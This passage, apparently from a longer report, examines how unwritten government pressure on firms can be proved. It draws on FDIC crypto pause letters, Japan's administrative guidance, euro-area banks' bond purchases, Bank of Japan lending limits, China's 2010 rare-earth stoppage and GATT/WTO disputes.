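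On 7 April 2022 the FDIC published a letter to financial institutions, headed "Notification of Engaging in Crypto-Related Activities", that was milder than its private pause letters. Grewal (2025), testifying to Congress as chief legal officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, cited both that notice and a private pause letter of 11 March 2022. At least one bank had therefore received a request to pause almost four weeks before the public notice.

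Coinbase got the letters through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal agencies' records, with some exemptions. History Associates, a consultancy working for Coinbase, requested them from the FDIC and sued the agency in June 2024. A judge compelled the FDIC to act, and it released 23 letters in late 2024. On 3 January 2025 it published a set with two more.

One of the letters that the FDIC (2025) released shows that a written request can come more than 17 months after a spoken exchange. A bank's managers presented a planned partnership to the agency at a virtual meeting on 6 May 2021, and the agency wrote to the bank's board of directors about it by secure email on 21 October 2022. The letter has the same heading as the public notice, so an outsider who saw only the subject line would have learned nothing about the bank's plans.

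The released letters support a narrower claim than some in the industry made. Grewal said they showed "a coordinated effort to stop a wide variety of crypto activity". Crypto companies had also long complained that regulators were pushing banks to close their accounts, a supposed campaign they called Operation Chokepoint 2.0. *FDIC 'Pause' Letters Focused On Banks' Crypto Activity* (Keely, 2025) reported that the FDIC had asked banks to pause certain crypto products but had stopped short of scrutinising ordinary services for crypto customers. The letters are therefore strong evidence that the FDIC asked banks to pause crypto products, but little evidence that regulators pushed banks to close crypto companies' accounts. Regulators may still have done so, because History Associates had asked for pause letters, and an examiner could have raised customers' accounts in conversation.

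An FDIC spokesperson declined to comment to Banking Dive on the January release. According to ForkLog, the FDIC argued in court that History Associates had no reasonable grounds to think its original request covered letters from outside the period it had specified, and offered to consider a separate request for those. BitDegree reported that History Associates alleged at least 150 related documents were missing from the release.

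A judge later found that the FDIC had broken the disclosure law by withholding the letters without reviewing each one, according to BitDegree's *FDIC Pays $188,440, Drops Fight Over Withheld Crypto Pause Letters*. The agency settled by paying $188,440 in legal fees and dropping its attempt to keep the letters confidential.

The FDIC still blacked out the names of banks, products and blockchains in the January set, so the effect of the requests is hard to check. Without a name, an outsider cannot look up whether a bank launched its product anyway, or whether the bank was already losing interest as crypto prices fell in 2022.

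### Japan's right to a written record

Japan tried to make officials create a record when they exert pressure, so that nobody would have to wait for archives to open. Its Administrative Procedure Act, which came into force in October 1994, bans officials from treating a firm worse for refusing guidance, but a firm can hardly prove such treatment if it cannot show what the official asked. *Administrative Guidance* (1998), a law article, notes that officials may give guidance orally.

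Article 35 requires officials to make clear the purpose and content of their guidance and who is responsible for it. If they give the guidance orally, they must put those points in writing when the recipient asks, unless doing so would cause special administrative difficulty. Under Article 36, an agency that plans to give the same guidance to many firms must draw up guidelines and, in general, publish them.

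Firms have rarely used their right to get guidance in writing. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications surveyed 20 central government bodies and 34 regional offices in 2006. In the three fiscal years from 2002 to 2004, they had issued written guidance on request 43 times, less than once per body or office. The ministry itself issued 33 of these, under the telecommunications law. The survey lists none from the Financial Services Agency, which supervises banks, or from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the successor to MITI. In the same period, agencies published 29 sets of guidelines for guidance to groups of firms.

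The low number has several possible explanations. A firm that will need the same official's goodwill next year may fear that asking for a document will look like preparing a lawsuit. Other firms may have agreed with the official. Some guidance is in writing from the start, and the survey counted only documents that recipients had asked for.

The same survey shows that in fiscal 2004 the agencies told 3,092 people or firms that they faced a penalty, such as a suspension of business, and invited them to explain themselves. In 2,336 of those cases, about three quarters, the recipient sent no explanation, although they already had an official notice and a reply could have helped them. Passivity or a weak case, rather than fear, probably explains some of this silence, and some of the reluctance to ask for guidance in writing too.

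The survey did not count how often officials gave oral guidance, so the share that was written down cannot be calculated. The 43 documents could be a tenth of the total or a tiny fraction.

Japan later expanded the law so that, from April 2015, firms could also ask an agency to stop guidance, and the ministry added these requests to its survey. In its 2017 survey, the ministry judged that the Act was working broadly as it should, and none of its three recommendations for improvement concerned guidance. That judgment covers how agencies handle the requests they receive but doesn't explain why firms make so few.

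### Which requests leave a file

How soon a file becomes public depends largely on who wants it. Coinbase had a commercial interest in the FDIC's letters, money for a lawsuit and a good idea of what to ask for, and it got some of them in under three years. Burns's diary entries for 1971 took 37 years to become public. A small firm that gets a similar letter may have no one to sue on its behalf. Anyone seeking the papers behind the unpublished American framework for AI releases can also try the Freedom of Information Act, but the FDIC's arguments about dates show that a request has to describe the records well.

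The best evidence also comes from a few countries. Britain and the United States have archives open to historians, and American courts can order agencies to release documents. Outsiders have no comparable access to Chinese regulators' recent files. Comparing opened files would therefore make democracies seem to use private pressure more than governments that keep their files closed, whether or not they do.

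Even in an open country, what the files show depends heavily on whether officials kept records. Hollom wrote a memo, Burns kept a diary, and Nixon recorded himself. If Hollom had telephoned and written nothing down, historians would probably have coded the first months of 1970 as a period of tight control. A request found in an archive proves that officials made it, but if none is found, they may have asked for nothing or asked in person.

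Disclosure can also change what officials write down. After a case like the FDIC's, a supervisor has a reason to call a bank instead of sending a letter. Under Japan's rules, the bank could ask for the request in writing, but the 2006 survey suggests it probably would not.

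## What lending and trade data reveal about hidden instructions

A successful request changes what firms do, and that change can show up in statistics even if nobody wrote the request down. If Hollom had left no memo in 1970, historians could still have looked for a rise in the banks' lending early that year. But lending also rises and falls for other reasons, so an analyst has to estimate what the banks would have done without the request.

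Analysts usually compare firms that officials can press with similar firms that they cannot, before and after the officials have a reason to press. Economists call this difference in differences. Suppose an analyst suspects that in April a central bank privately told domestic banks to lend less for property. Foreign-owned banks serve the same market but depend less on the central bank's goodwill. This table uses invented figures to show the annual growth of property loans at both groups.

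| | Before April | After April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic banks | 12% | 3% | −9 points |
| Foreign-owned banks | 10% | 6% | −4 points |

Growth at the foreign-owned banks fell by 4 points without any instruction, perhaps because fewer people wanted to buy houses. If growth at the domestic banks would have fallen by the same amount without the instruction, it would have been 8%. It was 3%, so the estimated effect of the instruction is 3 − 8 = −5 points. An analyst who looked only at the domestic banks would have estimated −9 points, and one who compared the two groups only after April would have estimated −3, because the domestic banks started 2 points ahead.

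The estimate is valid only if both groups would have slowed equally without the instruction. Analysts can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but they cannot observe what the domestic banks would otherwise have done. A randomized experiment would settle the matter, but no central bank will pressure randomly chosen banks for the sake of research. Researchers instead look for something that changes officials' reasons to apply pressure but has no other effect on the firms.

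### Banks that bought their own governments' bonds

During the euro-area debt crisis, banks in the weaker economies bought large amounts of their own governments' bonds. Foreign-owned banks in the same countries cut their holdings after May 2010. Some economists suspected that governments struggling to borrow had pressured domestic banks to buy the bonds.

Ongena, Popov and Van Horen (2019), in *The Invisible Hand of the Government*, tested this with confidential monthly balance sheets that the European Central Bank (ECB) collects. Their sample was 60 banks in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain from January 2009 to September 2012, of which 46 were domestic and 14 were majority foreign-owned. The foreign-owned banks served as the comparison group because they were less likely to need a rescue from the local government and less exposed to its threats.

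Ongena and colleagues used the dates on which a government's old bonds fell due to identify when it had reason to press banks. Governments sell new bonds mainly to repay old ones, and earlier governments had fixed the repayment dates years before. The amounts vary a lot from month to month. Greece had to refinance €2.6 billion in February 2012 and €22.4 billion in March, so its officials had far more reason to press banks in March, although the banks had hardly changed. They classed a month as "high-need" if the debt falling due was above the country's median.

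They also compared the crisis with the period before it, when governments could sell their bonds easily. A country's crisis began when the yearly cost of insuring its ten-year bonds against default rose above 3% of the insured sum and stayed there, which happened in January 2010 for Greece and September 2011 for Italy.

The outcome was each bank's monthly net purchases of its host government's bonds, as a percentage of its existing holdings. The table, calculated from the study's main estimates, shows how much more domestic banks bought than foreign-owned ones. It sets the gap in calm, low-need months at zero as a baseline.

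| | Low-need months | High-need months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm period | 0 | −2.7 points | −2.7 points |
| Crisis | 4.9 points | 9.3 points | 4.4 points |

The study's main result is the change in the last column, 4.4 − (−2.7) = 7.1 points. When governments were in trouble and had a lot of debt to refinance, domestic banks bought more than would be expected from their behaviour in other months and that of foreign-owned banks. The estimate has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 1 to 13.

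### Testing other reasons to buy

Banks can have selfish reasons to buy risky government bonds. A weak domestic bank will probably fail if its government defaults, so it may as well buy the high-yielding bonds and gamble that both survive. Economists call this risk-shifting. It would make domestic banks buy more throughout the crisis, and they did buy more, by 4.9 points a month even when governments had little to refinance. But risk-shifting does not explain the extra purchases in high-need months. Default risk, as measured by bond yields, was if anything lower then, and the result barely changed when Ongena and colleagues controlled for each bank's riskiness in each month.

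The domestic banks showed no pattern of buying other troubled governments' bonds, as they should have if they had been borrowing cheaply for short periods to buy any high-yielding bond. Nor did they buy more private securities in high-need months. Ongena and colleagues also ran the test on 45 banks in Germany, whose government had no trouble selling bonds, and found an effect of 0.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

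They tested several other possible explanations in the same way. The ECB lent banks about €1 trillion in two rounds, and leaving out those two months raised the estimate to 9.4 points. Foreign-owned banks bought less during the crisis, but no less in high-need months than in others, so their retreat does not explain the result. Under some alternative definitions of the crisis or of high need, the effect was only weakly significant, but it always had the same sign. It disappeared after September 2012, when the ECB set out a programme to support troubled governments' bonds.

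Domestic banks that had received state aid in or just after the 2008–09 financial crisis responded most, along with small banks and those with little capital or few liquid assets. Neither state ownership nor having politicians on the board made a measurable difference. This pattern fits the compliance condition better than it fits a chain of command, because a weak bank may need the government's help again. It also suggests that state ownership is an unreliable stand-in for state influence.

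The study is strong evidence that domestic banks helped their governments when help was most needed, but it is much weaker evidence that officials asked them to, and cannot prove it. A domestic bank's borrowing costs tend to follow its government's, so a failed bond sale would hurt the bank, especially if the sale was large. The bank could have bought bonds for that reason without a call from the finance ministry. Ongena and colleagues mention this motive themselves, and they use "moral suasion" to cover both governments that pressed banks and governments that colluded with them.

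The average domestic bank spent 18.6 months in the crisis, about half of them high-need months, so if the estimate is right, the effect averaged roughly 3.5% a month. Over 18.6 months, that comes to 65% of the €179 billion of home-government bonds the 46 banks held at the start, or about €117 billion. This total is a rough guide because it just adds up monthly percentages.

An outsider could not have done this study, because each bank's monthly figures are confidential. Popov worked at the ECB and Van Horen at the Bank of England.

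### How the Bank of Japan set lending limits

Researchers studying window guidance in Japan had an advantage over those studying the euro area, because they knew the instructions existed and, for some years, how much lending the central bank had allowed. They still disagreed for decades about whether the guidance worked.

*Japanese Corporate Investment and Bank of Japan Guidance of Commercial Bank Lending* (Hoshi, Scharfstein and Singleton, 1993) describes the procedure. Banks that were clients of the Bank of Japan regularly reported their loans and borrowing to it. The Bank then told them how much they could lend, usually by limiting the increase in their loans over the next quarter. Their next reports showed whether they had kept to the limit.

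The Bank's power to enforce the limits probably came from its own lending. Until the mid-1960s, the guidance mainly covered city banks (the big commercial banks) that borrowed heavily from it. A bank that ignored its limit could expect smaller loans from the Bank or a lower limit next time.

In early 1973 the guidance covered almost all the Bank's clients, including the larger foreign banks in Japan, and it also restrained loans to trading companies. From July 1977 the Bank largely accepted the banks' own lending plans but kept the system in reserve, and it imposed strict limits again in 1979. Guidance mattered little from 1982 to 1989. In the last quarter of 1990 the Bank cut the twelve city banks' net new lending by more than 30% from a year earlier, and in June 1991 it announced that it would stop using guidance.

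Compliance alone does not show whether lending limits restrained banks, as figures for limits and actual lending from 1978 to 1988 illustrate. In 1979 and early 1980, banks lent as much as their limits allowed, or slightly more. Hoshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the limits were holding lending down. Lending also matched the limits between 1985 and 1988, but this was because the Bank was approving whatever the banks planned.

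### Did the limits restrain total credit?

The economist Akiyoshi Horiuchi argued in the late 1970s that guidance to some lenders could not reduce total lending. City banks got part of their funds from the call market, where Japanese banks lend to one another for short periods. When the Bank tightened their limits, they needed less of this money and the market's interest rate fell. The lower rate led regional banks, which the limits did not cover, to lend more, until their extra loans fully replaced those the city banks no longer made.

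Other economists accepted the mechanism but argued that it offsets only part of the cut. Banks may hold more idle reserves when the call rate falls, because they lose less interest by doing so. The Bank of Japan also tended to lend banks less when the call rate was low, which left the regional banks with less money to lend.

The early statistical work was inconclusive, partly because researchers measured different things. Hugh Patrick found in 1962 that city banks had restrained themselves. In the tight period of 1957–58 they exceeded the Bank's lending forecast by 83% of the amount they had planned, compared with 153% the year before. These figures don't measure leakage, because they cover only the banks under guidance. Horiuchi looked at all private lenders from 1963 to 1975 and found no significant drop in loan growth when guidance was tight. He had only about fifty quarterly observations,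 so he could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Another economist, Furukawa, tried an indirect test. The offset cannot be complete if banks' idle reserves respond to the call rate, and Furukawa found in 1981 that they did. Horiuchi replied that the finding came from a few months in which the authorities had changed the reserve requirement, and that it disappeared when those months were excluded.

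Hoshi and colleagues found clear signs of leakage, chiefly to insurance companies, which the Bank did not restrict. From mid-1979 to mid-1980, insurers' lending to industry grew faster than banks' lending, and trust banks' lending growth slowed the most. The same happened in late 1989 and early 1990. Total loan growth still fell because city banks were by far the largest lenders.

They then asked whether the switch hurt companies, which could rarely raise money by selling bonds at that time. In quarterly data from 1971 to 1989, companies' stock of plant and equipment grew more slowly for about five quarters when the guided lenders' share of industrial loans fell, even after allowing for the call rate. If insurers had been perfect substitutes for banks, the share should not have mattered.

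They also compared 103 listed manufacturers that belonged to *keiretsu*, groups of companies tied together by shareholdings and by loans from the group's bank and insurers, with 23 that were independent. During 1979 and 1980, independent firms cut investment by about 76 yen for every 100 yen fall in cash flow, compared with about 30 yen in other years. Group firms made no measurable cut. The limits may therefore have mainly affected firms without a group lender, which national totals would not show.

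The timing weakens this result. Strict guidance overlapped with only the last three months of the companies' 1979 financial year, yet the effect was larger in 1979 than in 1980. Hoshi and colleagues concede that this casts some doubt on their explanation. The Bank of Japan also raised its official lending rate by 5.5 percentage points between April 1979 and April 1980, so firms that invested less may have been reacting to higher interest rates as much as to the limits. On balance, the limits restrained lending by the banks they covered, and some of that lending moved elsewhere. How much the limits cut total credit remains uncertain.

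### Comparison groups that are not independent

Leakage also distorts the difference-in-differences estimate, because lenders outside the limits are a poor comparison group if they pick up the lost customers. In the invented example, suppose one of the 6 points of growth at the foreign-owned banks came from borrowers the domestic banks had turned away. Without the instruction, foreign-owned banks would have grown by 5%, a fall of 5 points. Growth at domestic banks would have fallen by the same amount, to 7%. The true effect is then 3 − 7 = −4 points, so the estimate of −5 overstates it.

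The method instead underestimates the effect if officials press the comparison group too, as the Bank of Japan did with foreign banks in 1973. Suppose the central bank also privately pressed the foreign-owned banks, which cut their growth by 2 points. Without any pressure, foreign-owned banks would have grown by 8% and domestic banks by 10%. The true effect on domestic banks is then 3 − 10 = −7 points, larger than the estimate. If officials press every firm equally hard, the method finds no effect.

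Banks may also falsify the figures. Around 1990 each of the biggest Japanese city banks had about 1 trillion yen of "latent loans", which it moved off its books at the end of every quarter so that the quarterly statistics would show it following guidance.

These problems are likely to be worse in China, where the central bank, the People's Bank of China, also uses window guidance. The state controls the largest Chinese banks, and foreign banks are too small a part of the market to show what the others would have done without guidance. An analyst could compare banks with tight and loose limits, but the People's Bank does not generally publish each bank's limit. If reported bank loans slowed while lenders outside the limits grew faster, that would suggest guidance was restraining the banks. Higher interest rates or a stricter published rule on bank capital could produce the same pattern, so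 the analyst would need to know what else the authorities had changed at the time.

### The rare-earth embargo of 2010

In the autumn of 2010, analysts had to judge from outside whether China had secretly stopped selling rare earths to Japan. Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, batteries and electronics, and China then controlled more than 90% of the world's supply.

On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, called the Senkaku in Japan and the Diaoyu in China. Japan detained the captain and extended his detention on 19 September. Two days later, Japanese companies began reporting that their rare-earth shipments had stopped. The *New York Times* and the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* reported the stoppage on 23 September. Japan released the captain on 25 September.

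Chinese officials denied there was a ban. Premier Wen Jiabao said on 8 October that China "has not and will not obstruct the trade of rare earths". There was also an innocent explanation for a shortage, since China had announced in July that it was cutting its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%. One Japanese trading-house official expected the year's quota to run out by the end of September, although others in the industry thought it would last until at least late October.

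### What the customs figures showed

*How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (Johnston, 2013) used Japan's import statistics to test reports of a Chinese rare-earth embargo. Four ports handled nearly all of Japan's rare-earth imports, and Japanese customs sorted them into six categories, which gives 24 figures a month. If Chinese customs officials had enforced an order from Beijing everywhere, nearly all of those figures should have fallen steeply.

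From August to December 2010, a fall in one category at one port coincided with a fall in the same category at another in only about a third of cases. Between August and September, 46% of the figures rose, but Johnston points out that this may mean little, since ships need three to five days to cross and the stoppage began late in September. Between September and October, 17% rose, and between October and November 41% did, even though the *New York Times* was reporting in November that the ban was still in force. Johnston concludes that if China's leaders had ordered an embargo, it was "a very ragged one".

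The October figures are less reassuring than that verdict suggests. Only 17% of them rose, so 20 of the 24 were flat or falling in the first full month after the reported stoppage. They show that a complete embargo either never existed or did not hold. They could reflect officials slowing a large part of the trade for a few weeks, or exporters running out of quota. Johnston adds that earlier months had seen sharper drops, which nobody had called an embargo.

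Wang, Cook and Teixeira argue in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* that such figures are too coarse to rule out an embargo. A monthly total can hide a stoppage that began on the 21st and varied from week to week. Broad customs categories also mix scarce heavy rare earths, which high-tech firms most need, with cheap and plentiful metals such as cerium. They add that Japan's total imports might hold up if buyers found other suppliers, but this objection does not apply to Johnston's analysis, which looked at imports from China.

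Smuggling could also have kept Japan's import figures up. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) cites industry estimates that almost half of China's rare-earth exports came from illegal mines before 2010. If smugglers kept shipping after customs officials stopped the legal trade, Japan's imports would have fallen less than the order required. Vekasi presents this as a possibility, without direct evidence.

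### Testimony from the traders

Accounts from people trying to ship the metals were more consistent than the customs figures. Japan's economy ministry surveyed 152 firms that autumn, and 66 replied. All 31 respondents that traded in rare earths reported obstacles. According to Vekasi, 45% said goods had been held up in the customs area at Chinese ports, and 35% said customs had refused them permission to export. Wang and colleagues cite a 24 September report in the newspaper *Asahi* in which an executive at a rare-earth manufacturer in China said customs officials had told the company to stop exporting until the 29th.

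Vekasi acknowledges that Japanese firms had a motive to exaggerate because they wanted their government's help. The 86 firms that did not reply may also have had less to complain about. But the firms' accounts are specific, and some Chinese sources support them. On 26 September China's commerce minister, Chen Deming, suggested on television that Chinese companies might be pausing shipments out of patriotism. Chen was disputing who was behind the pause, but he took for granted that there was one. In late 2012 an article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, acknowledged that China had in fact halted shipments.

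Some deliberate interference with the trade is therefore more likely than not, though it probably fell well short of a complete ban. The customs figures were most useful for ruling out the total and lasting embargo that some commentators described. On their own, they would not have led anyone to conclude that interference was likely.

### Comparing Japan with other buyers

Johnston's test lacks a comparison group. American and European buyers faced the same Chinese quota but were not involved in the island dispute, so a sharper fall in shipments to Japan than to them would have pointed to the dispute as the cause. Wang and colleagues report that some shipments to the United States and Europe were also delayed in October and early November, which would have made the comparison less clear.

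Vekasi did compare Japan with the United States, but looked at how buyers reacted. The study used monthly data from 2005 to 2014 to measure how widely each country spread its rare-earth purchases, on an index from 0 for a single supplier to 1 for full diversification. After allowing for prices and export quotas, Vekasi found that Japan's index rose after September 2010, with an estimated effect of 0.144. The American estimate was 0.013, too small to distinguish from zero. China supplied more than 90% of Japan's rare-earth imports by quantity before the dispute and around 60% in early 2018.

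This is good evidence that the episode changed Japanese behaviour, but it can't show that Beijing gave an order. Companies that wrongly believed in an embargo would have looked for new suppliers just as urgently. Japan's government also offered about 42 billion yen in subsidies to reduce dependence on Chinese rare earths, so some of the gap between the two countries reflects Japanese policy.

The same comparison across buyers can reveal differences that a total hides. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026) examined six months of Chinese exports after the Busan accord of late 2025 between China and the United States. China's total exports of rare-earth magnets were higher than at any time in the preceding four years, but they were divided unevenly among its main trading partners.

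Even when a government order is public, its effect can be hard to identify from trade data. On 6 January 2026 China announced controls on exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses (RSIS, *Rare Earth and Southeast Asia*, 2026). StratNews Global's *Japanese Rare-earth Imports From China Down By 5.7% This Year* reported that Japan's rare-earth imports from China that month were 5.7% lower than a year before, and that it was unclear whether the two countries' dispute was the cause. Nvidia's chip sales in China are similarly hard to interpret, because American export rules, Chinese instructions and local competitors can all reduce them at once.

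### Who gave the order

Even a clear drop in trade would not have shown who caused it. Chinese specialists told Johnston that customs officials might have slowed export approvals on their own initiative because they expected relations with Japan to get worse, though Johnston thought this unusually bold for Chinese bureaucrats. Other accounts point to the central leadership. The stoppage reportedly began on 21 September, the same day that Wen made a tough public demand for the captain's release, and Japanese officials later told researchers that they had understood at the time that Beijing had issued an order. Import statistics would look the same whether the fall in shipments was caused by customs officials, the central leadership or, as Chen suggested, patriotic companies.

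To seek a legal remedy, Japan needed to know which was true, because a government that brings a case at the World Trade Organization has to show that the other state is responsible for the measure. Three weeks into the episode, Physics Today's *Trade officials consider how to react to China's rare-earth policy* (2010) noted that an embargo Beijing neither acknowledged nor documented was hard to challenge there.

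## How courts and trade panels prove an unwritten order

Japan never asked a trade tribunal to rule on the 2010 rare-earth stoppage. Instead, in 2012 it joined the United States and the European Union in challenging China's published export quotas and duties, and they won. A complainant can also win against an unwritten order, as happened in the leading case, where Japan was the defendant.

### Japan's chip exports

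In the mid-1980s American chipmakers accused Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices. Under an agreement of September 1986, the American government suspended its proceedings against them. In return, Japan promised to encourage its companies to buy foreign chips and to monitor its own chipmakers' costs and export prices, including prices on sales to countries other than the United States.

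The European Economic Community (EEC) complained that this monitoring was raising the price its companies paid for chips. It brought the case under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade before the WTO. Article XI of the treaty bans restrictions on exports other than duties and charges, whether a government applies them through quotas, licences or "other measures".

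The GATT panel report *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988) describes how MITI, Japan's industry ministry, repeatedly met producers and exporters and asked them to avoid dumping. Manufacturers had to report their costs and exporters their prices, and an exporter who failed to report, or lied, risked six months' penal servitude or a fine of 200,000 yen. When MITI found a price "extremely below cost", it told the company of its concern. It also published quarterly demand forecasts and urged manufacturers to keep output in line with them.

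Japan argued that it had restricted nothing, since only the reporting duty was binding. It said that MITI was merely monitoring and had never refused an export licence because of a price, and that companies avoided dumping because they feared foreign duties. It also said that Japanese society was "not so feudalistic" that firms would readily accept non-binding requests.

The panel rejected the argument about legal force because Article XI of the treaty refers to "measures", not to laws or regulations, so a measure's legal status does not determine whether the article covers it. Japan had also taken the opposite position in an earlier dispute about farm imports, where it needed to show that its limits on domestic farm output were governmental. It argued then that if such measures were effective, it did not matter whether they were mandatory.

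Governments make requests of industry all the time, and the panel accepted that many of them are not measures in this sense. It set two criteria for those that are:

1. There are reasonable grounds to believe that "sufficient incentives or disincentives" existed for the non-mandatory measures to take effect.
2. The operation of the measures was "essentially dependent on Government action or intervention".

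If a set of requests meets both, the panel reasoned, it differs from a mandatory rule only in form.

### Applying the two criteria

On incentives, the panel reasoned that by April 1987 every Japanese chipmaker must have known that its government had assured the United States that Japanese companies were not selling below cost in other markets. A company that sold below cost would put Japan in breach of that promise, and MITI had the data to identify it.

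This explains little about the companies' motives. The panel never named a loss that MITI would inflict on a disobedient firm, although the compliance condition would require one. It also conceded that these circumstances were not enough to ensure compliance, since some producers and exporters had continued their earlier practices after the agreement.

That concession helped the EEC on the second criterion. From September 1986 to January 1987, when MITI's controls were looser, companies made and sold more than MITI later considered real demand. MITI then tightened the controls. It lowered the threshold for needing an export licence from 1 million yen per shipment to 50,000 yen, revised its forecasts and repeated its requests. The panel concluded that the companies' restraint depended on this intervention.

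The best evidence came from Japan itself, in a position paper it gave the Americans in April 1987 to persuade them that it was keeping its promise. In it, Japan said that it "exercised administrative guidance to achieve production cut-backs". According to a passage the EEC quoted from the paper, MITI had guided companies to produce 23% less in the first quarter of 1987 than in the last quarter of 1986, and 32% less in the second. Japan also told the panel that if manufacturers pursued their own profits and ignored MITI's concern, "the whole dumping prevention mechanism would collapse". Japan meant this to show that the companies were cooperating freely, but the panel took it as confirmation that MITI's role was essential.

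Market data played a small part. Singapore said the price of DRAMs, the most common type of memory chip, had risen from $1.80 to at least $2.70 since the agreement. The panel noted some evidence of higher export prices but thought the data unclear, because demand, exchange rates and product cycles also affect prices. Without the position paper, the EEC would have had a much weaker case.

The EEC lost its other main claim, which concerned the promise to buy foreign chips. MITI had asked Japan's main chip users, by letter and in meetings with the ten largest, to buy more from abroad. The EEC argued that the users would understand this as a request to favour American suppliers. The panel called that conjecture. It found no such preference in MITI's guidance, and Japan's figures showed sales from other foreign countries growing faster than American ones.

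The panel did not, however, have a confidential side letter to the 1986 agreement, which became public later. The letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. It covered all foreign firms, so it would not have proved favouritism towards Americans. But its absence shows that a tribunal can examine an arrangement closely and still miss a central document.

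GATT's governing council adopted the report on 4 May 1988 (Raghavan, 1988, *Semi-Conductor Panel Report Adopted, But*). The practical change was modest. In March 1989 Japan announced that it would collect export prices only after shipment (Raghavan, 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*), so MITI could still see who had sold cheaply, but not until the chips had left.

### Korea's banks and the rescue of Hynix

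Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, was close to collapse when its creditors rescued it through four transactions between December 2000 and October 2001. In the last, they turned almost 3 trillion won of debt into shares and forgave another 1.45 trillion. The US Commerce Department decided that the Korean government was behind the rescue and imposed duties of 44.29% on Hynix's chips to offset the subsidy.

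Under WTO rules, private money counts as a subsidy if a government "entrusts or directs a private body" to provide it. Some of Hynix's creditors were public bodies, but others were private banks in which the state had a large stake, a small stake or none. For all the private banks, the Commerce Department had to show entrustment or direction.

Korea challenged the duties, and the first panel read "entrusts" and "directs" as "delegation" and "command". On appeal in 2005, the WTO Appellate Body found this too narrow. It held that a government entrusts a firm by giving it responsibility for a task, and directs a firm by exercising authority over it, which can be subtler than a command. Encouragement and policy statements are not enough by themselves. The Appellate Body expected most cases to involve "some form of threat or inducement", and it noted that Korea accepted that "guidance" could sometimes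 be direction.

The Commerce Department had no document ordering a bank to lend. It argued in steps, that the government had a policy of saving Hynix, that it had influence over the creditors and that it had used this influence to press them. Its evidence included the following:

- Regulators had raised the limits on lending to a single borrower so that banks could lend more to Hynix.
- A financial regulator had attended a creditors' meeting and urged the banks to carry out what the creditors had resolved.
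- An internal paper of Kookmin Bank gave nine reasons for joining a loan to Hynix, one of which was a government policy. The bank had also warned American investors that government policy might influence its lending.
- A regulator had threatened to fine Hana Bank unless it lent to another company in the Hyundai group, to which Hynix had belonged.

The panel asked whether each of these items, on its own, showed direction. It found that none did and ruled for Korea. The Appellate Body held that this method was wrong, because a piece of circumstantial evidence rarely proves anything unless it is considered with the rest.

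An example with invented numbers shows why it matters to weigh the items together. Suppose an investigator starts out 20% confident that officials directed the banks, or odds of 1 to 4, and each of the four items is twice as likely to turn up if they did as if they did not. One item raises the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%, which is a poor basis for a ruling. All four raise them to 16 to 4, or 80%. This assumes that the items are independent. If two came from the same source and the second added nothing, the odds would be 8 to 4, or 67%.

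Korea also pointed out that Korea First Bank, which the government had allegedly threatened, declined to join one of the four transactions, a programme to refinance Hynix's bonds. The Appellate Body replied that a refusal may be evidence that officials did not direct the bank but does not prove it, since a bank can defy an instruction and accept the consequences. If the bank provides no money, though, there is no subsidy. The law, too, therefore treated whether an instruction existed and whether it had any effect as separate questions.

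The ruling is limited evidence about Korea because the Appellate Body did not decide whether the government had directed the banks. It reversed the panel after reviewing how the panel had judged the American investigation, but it did not weigh the evidence afresh. The WTO made no recommendation, so the United States did not have to change anything.

Japan imposed similar duties, and Korea challenged those too. *Japan – Countervailing Duties on Dynamic Random Access Memories from Korea*, a commentary on that dispute, reports that the panel accepted that the government had directed private creditors in the October 2001 rescue but not in a similar one in December 2002. The difference was a report that Deutsche Bank had written for the creditors before the second rescue. The Appellate Body again criticised the panel's handling of the evidence. Still, an outside adviser's report makes it easier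 for a creditor to claim that it acted for commercial reasons, so such a report is useful to a government that wants to hide its role.

### Argentina's import deals

Argentina's case involved far more companies. From at least 2009, officials told importers individually what they had to do to keep importing or to obtain certain benefits. In its 2015 report, the WTO Appellate Body listed five demands: match imports with exports, import less, use more local parts, invest in Argentina, and keep profits in the country. No published law contained them. Companies accepted them in signed agreements or in letters to the government.

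Newspapers covered the resulting deals because they were odd. Porsche's importer agreed to export wine and olive products, and BMW promised to export milled rice. Hyundai reportedly committed to exporting more than $157 million of goods, including peanuts, wine and biodiesel.

Officials could enforce the demands through a public import procedure. From February 2012 nearly every importer had to file an electronic declaration in advance, and an agency could block it by entering an "observation". The system often did not show the reason, so the importer had to ask the agency. In some cases the Secretariat of Domestic Trade then required a promise to export before it would give its approval, a condition that was not public.

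The European Union, the United States and Japan had to prove an unwritten measure, the trade lawyers' term for a government policy that exists in practice though no published text contains it. They filed hundreds of exhibits, listed in the panel reports, WTO's *Argentina – Measures Affecting the Importation of Goods*. The main kinds had different weaknesses:

| Kind of evidence | Example | Weakness |
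|---|---|---|
| Ministry press releases | Volkswagen's plan to turn an $816 million trade deficit into a $538 million surplus | Officials wanted to advertise success |
| Company statements to investors | Earnings calls by the machinery makers AGCO and Scania | Managers may blame the state for poor results |
| Business surveys | Polls by the American Chamber of Commerce in Argentina in 2012 | Firms with complaints are likelier to answer |
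| Sworn statements | Two from officers of an unnamed "Company X" | Outsiders cannot check an anonymous firm |
| Companies' letters to officials | The few that the complainants could obtain | They may not be typical |
| A notary's certificate | A notary attested to having seen four signed agreements | The panel could not read the agreements |

Most of these sources had a motive to exaggerate, but their motives differed. A minister boasting of a deal and a manager complaining to shareholders about it have little reason to invent the same demand, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a dozen newspaper stories that rely on one press release.

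The panel also asked Argentina for copies of 30 agreements, 29 of them distinct. Argentina did not deny that they existed but refused to provide them, arguing that it had no duty to make its opponents' case and that the panel did not need the documents. The panel disagreed, because WTO rules let it request information and Argentina was best placed to supply it. The panel drew inferences from the refusal.

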